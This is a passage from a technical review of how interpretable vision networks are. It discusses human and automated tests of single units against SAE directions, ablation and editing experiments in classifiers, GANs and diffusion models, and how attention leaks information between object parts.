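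*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports on a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer whose synthetic image people described as "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". Under 5 per cent of the units in this layer had synthetic images that people consistently recognised as objects. People were asked about familiar objects, though, so a unit that responds to a texture would also have failed.

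A stricter test is whether people can predict how changing an image will affect a unit's activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked participants to predict the effect of covering part of an image, such as a dog's head. The researchers found no evidence that synthetic images gave people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives.

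### Single units against dictionary directions

If a unit mixes several patterns, people should find it easier to recognise a direction that isolates one of them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, using ResNet50 and VGG16, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They started with 80 units in each network. For each unit, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and learned a dictionary of ten directions from the whole layer's activations. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

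The dictionary method was non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations A as ZDᵀ. D is the dictionary, Z contains the amount of each direction in each picture, and neither matrix can have negative entries.

The team recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. Each person judged either units or directions. In the first experiment, participants could sometimes rule out an answer without working out what the strong pictures had in common. For example, if the weak pictures showed monkeys, a new picture of a monkey was probably the wrong answer. For the other two experiments, the team therefore chose weak pictures from the same object classes as the strong ones, or from related classes.

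| Network | Weak pictures | Single units, % correct | Directions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any class | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50 | Related classes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | Related classes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

The directions scored higher every time. In ResNet50, their lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points when the shortcut became harder to use, so the shortcut is unlikely to explain their higher scores. Directions from deeper layers also tended to score higher, while single units showed no clear trend with depth.

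The choice between units and directions changes which network looks more interpretable. With single units, the two networks are about equal, and VGG16 is slightly ahead. With directions, ResNet50 leads by 3.6 points. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more units, which makes its single units look worse. To measure this spread, they used

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

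where p is the number of units in the layer, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's weights (ignoring signs) and ‖d‖₂ is its length. H is 1 if the direction uses only one unit and 0 if it weights all units equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread equally over 100 units would score 0.40, and one spread over about 86 would score 0.45. So both networks distribute these patterns widely, and the difference between them is modest. Colin and colleagues take the lower score as a sign of more superposition, although spread alone doesn't prove it.

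The networks' outputs seem to depend on the directions, since changing them affected the class scores at least as much as changing single units did. But finding ten directions in 300 related pictures is easier than finding thousands for a whole layer, so the result is good evidence against relying on single units but weaker evidence for large SAE dictionaries.

### Replacing participants with a program

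In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) automated the standard task. Their program compares each new picture with the nine strong ones, using a measure of visual similarity based on another network's activations. It then picks the new picture with the closest match.

The program's choices matched the human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected for ResNet50 with an AUC of 0.71 in the early layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, where Network Dissection found most part units, so the program is a poor guide at those depths.

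Klindt and colleagues also scored units and directions by the average similarity among the five pictures that activated each one most. In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on small pictures, directions found by k-means clustering scored higher than single units. Adding two units usually lowered the score, but some pairs scored higher than either unit alone.

However, clusters also beat single units in untrained networks. One likely reason is that even random filters respond similarly to pictures with similar colours, so clusters of activations contain pictures that look alike. In the trained network, the clusters' advantage in the automated task was largest when the program compared only colours. A direction can therefore look more coherent than a unit without representing a part or anything else the network has learned. This may also explain some of the advantage that Colin and colleagues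 found with human participants.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later introduced an automated score that correlates well with human results. VGG16 scored slightly higher than ResNet50 (89.3 against 87.4 per cent), but these scores are for single units, so the ranking might change with directions.

### Pointing and naming in vision transformers

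Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that the shortcut in the standard task can distort comparisons between networks. They replaced the nine strong pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the transformer ViT-B/32, because the weak pictures still helped them rule out an answer.

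In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, since ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own. But dividing each gain by the largest possible gain gives about 0.57 for both networks. Differences of a few points in this task are therefore weak evidence that one network is more interpretable than another.

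Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by ruling out a wrong picture. In both, participants see a synthetic image for an SAE latent and nine of the pictures that activate it most, with heatmaps showing where the latent is active. In the pointing task, they click where they expect the latent to be active in a new picture. In the naming task, they describe the latent in a sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

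The pointing score depends on the percentile of the heatmap's value at the click. A click on the heatmap's average value scores 50, and a click on its highest value scores 100. If the average is at the 70th percentile and the click is at the 94th, the score is 50 + 50 × (94 − 70)/(100 − 70) = 90. Colin and colleagues treat 50 as chance, but random clicks on this heatmap would average only 40. The average tends to fall at a higher percentile in more concentrated heatmaps, so latents that are active in a small area score a little lower than they should.

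The naming task has two scores. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and crops of the top pictures where the latent is most active, with chance at about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

The study compared two transformers trained on labelled pictures, ViT-S and ViT-B, with four foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many later uses. It tested 545 to 1,305 latents per model and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The table gives the median scores and confidence ratings.

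| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below the same-sized ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about what latents represent in DINOv2, which had the lowest pointing and agreement scores, so their confidence is a poor sign that they are right.

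The naming result is fairly robust. The two supervised transformers also ranked highest with each of six alternative models for scoring the descriptions. The pointing result depends more on how the heatmaps are made. With a second heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance and that there is no trade-off between them. Six models are too few to establish the first claim. Pointing scores had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 with performance at outlining objects and regions. For plausibility, the correlations were −0.60 and −0.77. None of these is statistically significant, though with six models a correlation has to be about 0.8 in size to be significant. The more capable models were clearly not easier to interpret, but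 a trade-off is still possible.

The concentration of a latent's activation within a picture did predict interpretability. It was measured by applying H to the heatmap's pixels instead of a direction's weights, and its correlation was 0.91 with pointing and 0.99 with plausibility. This is encouraging for parts, because a small active region gives people something definite to look at. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, did better than DINOv2 on all three measures. But the study didn't compare latents with labelled parts, and a small region may equally be a patch of texture.

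Scoring part names also requires crops. For one latent, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" got the same plausibility score on whole pictures. On crops, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored higher (0.29 versus 0.261).

### Predicting activations from captions

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used a language model both to explain a latent and to test the explanation. The method, adapted from research on language models, has four steps:

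1. Divide each picture into a 4-by-4 grid, and have a captioning model describe each square.
2. Give a language model the captions from five of the latent's top pictures, along with its activation in each square, and ask what makes the latent active.
3. Give the language model this explanation and the captions from ten other pictures, five of them top pictures and five random, and have it predict the activation in each square.
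4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the autointerpretability score.

In one test, the average score was 0.35 with the right captions and −0.01 when the captions were shuffled, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared this score with six common SAE measures, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and the monosemanticity score. They used 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and image dataset. Neither the autointerpretability score nor the monosemanticity score correlated strongly with any other measure. Among the remaining measures, only three pairs had a correlation above 0.6 in absolute value, and two of those had the opposite sign from what was expected.

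Some of this disagreement may come from the SAEs, which were unusually dense. Each had 12,288 latents. In one type, about half were active for an average patch, and in another about a fifth were. For comparison, Colin and colleagues allowed 38 active latents per patch. The measures might agree better on sparser SAEs.

Whether units or SAE latents score higher can depend on the measure. In DINOv2's final layer, SAE latents had a higher autointerpretability score than the original units (0.35 against 0.28) but a slightly lower monosemanticity score (0.050 against 0.060).

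The human check was small, with 16 of 21 participants giving usable answers about only two latents, which responded to tree branches and water. Participants studied five pictures for each latent, then predicted whether its activation would be low, medium or high in every square of ten more pictures. For the 14 pictures in which the latent was active somewhere, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

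The language model tended to do well on the same pictures as people. But the study used only two latents, so it can't show whether the score would rank latents as people would. Both latents also represented the background, although the pictures were of birds.

The grid makes small parts hard to find. It divides each 224-pixel-wide picture into 16 squares, each 56 pixels wide. A bird's bill will often share a square with much of its head, and the caption may not mention the bill. Averaging over a square also dilutes the activation. Each square contains 16 of DINOv2's patches, so a latent with an activation of 8 on one patch and 0 on the others averages only 0.5. The team also selected the latents with the highest average activation over whole pictures, which favours large regions such as water. The label-based scores of Klotz and colleagues don't depend on captions, but they work only for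 labelled attributes.

### Asking people about parts

Benou and Riklin Raviv asked 32 volunteers whether highlighted image regions were meaningful parts of an object. Each question named the object, such as a burrito, and showed three pictures with one local latent's activation highlighted. The volunteers accepted the learned links between local and global latents more often than links based on co-occurrence, although the survey covered only ten links of each kind.

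Under the instructions, the whole object also counted as a valid region, so a latent for entire cars would pass as a part of "car". A "yes" shows that the latent is active on the right object, but not that it separates a wheel or a door from the rest.

In a second survey, the volunteers chose names for 15 local latents from four options, including "none of the above". They preferred names from the patch-based version of CLIP-Dissect to those from the original. The survey included only latents that the two methods had named differently, so it doesn't measure how often either method is right overall.

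## Switching units off, editing images and hiding parts

A unit can match a label even if no later layer uses it, and activations at the position of a wheel may also carry information about the rest of the car. Comparing activations with labels can't detect either problem, so researchers switch units on or off and see how the output changes, or hide part of a picture and check what information the activations still contain.

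### Removing units from a scene classifier

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had found that only a few of AlexNet's filters mattered for any one kind of object. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* tested this more thoroughly on a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The team switched off the 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer one at a time, by setting each unit's activation to zero, and ranked them by how much accuracy fell for a given class. They then removed groups of units without retraining and measured accuracy on new pictures.

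For a single class, the task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a ski resort. Both answers had equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

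The four most important units match snow, mountains, trees and houses. Other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

These figures also suggest why earlier removal experiments seemed to show that such units hardly matter. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Without its 20 ski resort units, VGG-16 almost stopped recognising ski resorts, but its overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points because that figure is an average over hundreds of classes.

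The layer may still contain information about ski resorts when accuracy is near 50 per cent. A network that never outputs "ski resort" also has 50 per cent accuracy, and removing the units that raise the score for that class could cause this even if the other 492 still respond to snow. Networks can often lose many units and regain their accuracy after retraining. The experiment therefore shows which units the existing later layers rely on, but not where all the information is.

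This is also stronger evidence about objects than about parts. The layer's units matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. The team had added the top, bottom, left and right halves of all 335 kinds of object as part labels. These halves, which are not parts that people name, make up about 1,340 of the 1,452 part labels.

### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The generator trains against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. A "tree unit" in a generator is active before the picture exists, so it can't be detecting a tree. It may help draw one, or it may only be active at the same time as the units that do.

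To tell these apart, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, forced sets of units on and off. They measured the average causal effect:

effect = average amount of the object with the units on − average amount with the units off

Suppose trees fill 40 per cent of the tested positions when the units are on and 10 per cent when they are off, a difference of 0.3. Dividing this by the usual share of trees, say 0.2, gives 1.5. The division makes effects on common and rare objects comparable. A layer of 512 units has too many possible sets to test, so the team gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the strengths together to maximise the effect.

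In a network that generates pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the units chosen. Tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were also harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if nearly all the training pictures contain it, as with chairs in conference rooms.

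*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports experiments on a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, one unit's activation predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a picture would have a large window, but some large windows appeared while the unit was inactive. Both results suggest distributed coding, where several units together represent one kind of object.

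The team also set 20 door units to a high value at one position at a time. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. Although the values were always the same, each new door matched its building in size and style. These units therefore seem to control whether a door appears, while the surrounding activations determine what it looks like.

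The 20 units that fail to produce doors in the sky do produce them elsewhere, so they represent doors in some sense, but later layers can cancel their effect. Therefore, when an intervention on a unit changes nothing, the unit may still have a role in other contexts.

### Several controls for one part

StyleGAN2, a later GAN, has a number for each activation map that controls how strongly the map varies. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, call these numbers style channels. They tied channels to regions of the picture, such as hair or wheels, in four steps:

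1. Generate a picture and calculate how much each square of a 32-by-32 grid would change if the channel's value changed slightly.
2. Keep the most sensitive squares, as many as the region covers.
3. Count how many of these are inside the region, and divide by the square of the region's size.
4. Repeat for 1,000 pictures. The channel counts as locally active if the same region scores highest in most of them, and at least twice as often as any other region.

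The division in step 3 favours small regions. If 100 of 200 squares fall on the hair, the score is 100/200² = 0.0025. If 8 of 20 fall on the mouth, the score is 8/20² = 0.02, although the mouth has the smaller share of hits.

The table shows the results for three generators. The numbers of channels per region are calculated from the published percentages.

| Pictures | Channels tested | Locally active | Most common regions |
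|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 | Clothes (about 650), hair (about 390) |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 | Windows (about 300), wheels (about 250) |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 | Beds (about 115) |

Many of these channels probably do similar things or nothing people would notice, since a wheel doesn't have 250 separate properties. When Wu and colleagues changed the most localised face channels one at a time and judged the results by eye, 19 of the top 20 for eyebrows made a meaningful change, but only 6 of the top 20 for ears did. Some channels also had the same effect, such as changing the size of the lips.

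Ears are the clearest example of one part with several controllable factors. Wu and colleagues show four channels that act on the ear region and, between them, separately control whether the ear is visible, its shape, and whether it has an earring. Someone looking for a single "ear unit" would find several candidates, none of which represents the ear as a whole.

Wu and colleagues then searched for channels by attribute instead of by region. For each of 26 attributes, they took 1,000 generated faces that clearly had it and looked for channels whose values differed consistently from those in ordinary faces. They checked the top 30 channels by hand. For 16 attributes, at least one channel changed the attribute without obviously changing anything else. They found no such channel for the other ten, which included "big nose" and "young".

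The match between attributes and channels was often not one-to-one:

- Grey hair had one channel.
- A fringe had eight, each producing a different style. Three of them also controlled a receding hairline.
- Black hair and blond hair shared a channel, which probably runs from dark to light.
- Youth had no channel of its own, but wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had one. Age affects several parts of a face, and here it takes several channels to change it.

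Wu and colleagues also calculated Eastwood and Williams's scores. The style channels scored 0.75 for disentanglement and 0.87 for completeness, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for the 512 numbers from which StyleGAN2 computes them. Each channel is a weighted sum of those numbers plus an offset, so the channels contain no new information, but they fit the attributes better, perhaps because each channel acts on just one activation map. The scores are probably higher than they would be for ordinary faces, because the test used only the 2 per cent of pictures at each extreme of every attribute.

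"StyleSpace Analysis" introduced attribute dependency to measure how cleanly an edit changes one attribute. A face is edited until a classifier's score for the target attribute, such as grey hair, has moved by a set amount. Attribute dependency is the average change in the scores for all other attributes, each measured in standard deviations. If the only other attributes are glasses and lipstick, and their scores move by 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.2. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing single channels gave lower dependency than two earlier methods that change many channels at once.

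Classifier errors limit what this method can show. A lipstick classifier trained on photographs where almost only women wear lipstick may miss it on a man. Very strong edits also produce unrealistic faces, on which the classifiers' outputs are unpredictable.

### Later tests in diffusion models

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the activations of such a model and looked for latents related to facial attributes. Their editing precision ratio divides the average change in the target attribute by the average change in the others. If the target is smiling and its score changes by 9 while the other scores change by 2 on average, the ratio is 4.5.

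With a single latent, the ratio was 4.465 for smiling but only 1.060 for a big nose, which means the nose score changed about as much as the scores for unrelated attributes did on average. These figures come from 32 pictures per attribute and vary widely between pictures. They also compare raw classifier scores, which may have different ranges for smiles and noses.

Classifiers detected attributes more accurately when they used more latents. Accuracy for smiling rose from 67.1 per cent with only the best latent to 99.3 per cent with 16, and accuracy for big noses rose from 67.5 to 81.8 per cent. However, changing more latents at once made image edits less precise. The number of latents that count as representing a smile therefore depends on whether the experimenter is detecting smiles or editing them into images.

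The edits are weaker evidence about the latents than they seem. He and colleagues move the activations along a separate direction that they trained to produce the attribute, rather than along the latent's own dictionary direction, so a clean smile may result as much from this training as from the latent.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion v1.4, and used the dictionary directions themselves to edit images. To move a dog into one quarter of the picture, they added the directions of all latents labelled "dog" at positions in that quarter and subtracted them everywhere else.

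Changing the layout this way worked only early in generation. By the middle, the layout was fixed, and the same kind of edit distorted the picture or replaced what was already there, in one case turning a teacup into a book. Adding a direction for a cartoon or painted style worked only in the middle stage. Late edits of either kind changed little more than fine texture. A researcher who tested a "dog" latent only late in generation could wrongly conclude that it has no effect on where dogs appear.

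The level of detail also changed during generation. In one example, the latents for "church" covered the entire building midway through. By the end, they left out the doors and windows, where the model seemed to have more specific latents.

Tinaz and colleagues needed strong edits to move objects. They suspect that skip connections, which carry activations past the edited layer, let the original information through. Editing an important latent may therefore have only a weak effect if the same information has another route.

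### Reading one part's attributes from another part

Switching units on and off tests what they do, but not whether activations at a part's position represent that part. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this with photographs of birds and faces in which each attribute label, such as wing colour or bill shape, belongs to a part. They produced part masks with an existing method that needs no part labels, then matched the masks to named parts.

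They compared two ways of getting a vector for each part from a frozen vision transformer. The first, late masking, is how most part-based methods work:

1. Pass the whole picture through the network.
2. Average the final patch vectors inside the part's mask.

By then, attention has mixed information between the parts. Early masking prevents this:

1. Use the same masks to assign every patch to a part before the first layer.
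2. Give each part its own copy of the class token.
3. Block attention between different parts in every layer, so that the head's class token receives information only from patches on the head.
4. Use each part's final class token as its vector.

In both cases, the team trained a linear classifier on each part's vectors to predict the attributes of all the parts. Part specificity is the mean average precision with vectors from the part whose attributes are being predicted, minus the mean average precision with vectors from other parts. If the mean average precision for head attributes is 0.40 with head vectors and 0.38 with vectors from other parts, part specificity is 0.02.

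| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With late masking in DINOv3, using a vector from the correct part of the bird improved precision by only about 0.02 over using one from the wrong part.

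Low specificity doesn't prove leakage by itself, because a bird's head colour may be predictable from its wing colour alone. But these correlations between parts are the same with early masking, so they can't explain the difference between the two procedures. They probably do explain why early masking helps less for birds than for faces, since wearing a hat and smiling are only weakly correlated.

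Late masking averages patch vectors while early masking uses a class token, so some of the difference may come from the readout. However, the other results fit the leakage explanation. All parts predicted an attribute about equally well with late masking, but the wrong parts did clearly worse with early masking.

Aniraj and colleagues also tested chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. They checked how often the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the outline. For RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped in 53 per cent of cases with late masking and 62 per cent with early masking. Even 62 per cent is not very good, because any overlap counted, however small.

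### What leakage means for scores based on location

The representation of an image patch on the wing may also carry information about other parts, such as the colour of the head or the shape of the bill. This affects every score that compares locations, including IoU, pointing tasks and correlations between latent maps and part outlines. A latent that is active exactly on the wing in every picture might still be responding to a species that the network recognised from its head.

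These scores can still be useful despite leakage, because a wing patch can contain plenty of information about the wing and the network may not use the leaked information. But to find out what a latent depends on, researchers need to change the head and the wing separately, as Klotz and colleagues did for bird attributes with edited pairs of pictures. Convolutional networks may have the same problem in their deeper layers, where receptive fields cover most of an object, although Aniraj and colleagues tested only transformers.

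Leakage can affect which regions a method finds. Aniraj and colleagues trained a model to divide birds into parts while predicting their attributes. When every patch carries information about the whole bird, the model can predict leg colour without finding the legs. The parts it found matched the labelled ones with an adjusted Rand index of 50.3. Adding a second network with early masking raised the index to 73.9, because a mask now had to cover a part before the model could use it. On faces, the index rose from 49.5 to 97.5.

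### Why a network might mix parts, and the limits of masking

Mixing information between parts may help recognition. When Aniraj and colleagues used only the strictly local second network, average precision on face attributes fell from 72.0 to 63.5 per cent. On X-rays, a different accuracy score fell from 87.6 to 81.0. For birds, the drop was only from 34.7 to 34.2, so most bird attributes must be recognisable from the part itself.

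Adding the predictions of the unrestricted and local networks gave the best results on all three datasets, with 73.9 for faces, 88.4 for X-rays and 36.3 for birds. This suggests that context and local detail complement each other, but combining two networks often improves accuracy anyway. The combined model also takes about twice as long to run. A blurred mouth is easier to interpret with the eyes in view, so mixing information about the eyes into the mouth's patches can help a network. But the same mixing makes it harder for a doctor to tell whether a diagnosis came from the lung or from a drainage tube next to it.

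Most networks learn from whole pictures, so masking may lower accuracy partly because a wing with nothing around it is unfamiliar. This is less likely to explain the drop on faces, because Aniraj and colleagues trained the second network further on separated parts.

Hiding a part also doesn't hide its shape, which was already a problem when Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out parts. Early masking leaves no black region, but a transformer receives the position of each visible patch, so their arrangement could reveal a long bill or a raised wing. The masks came from a network that processed the whole bird, so their shapes may contain some information from other parts.
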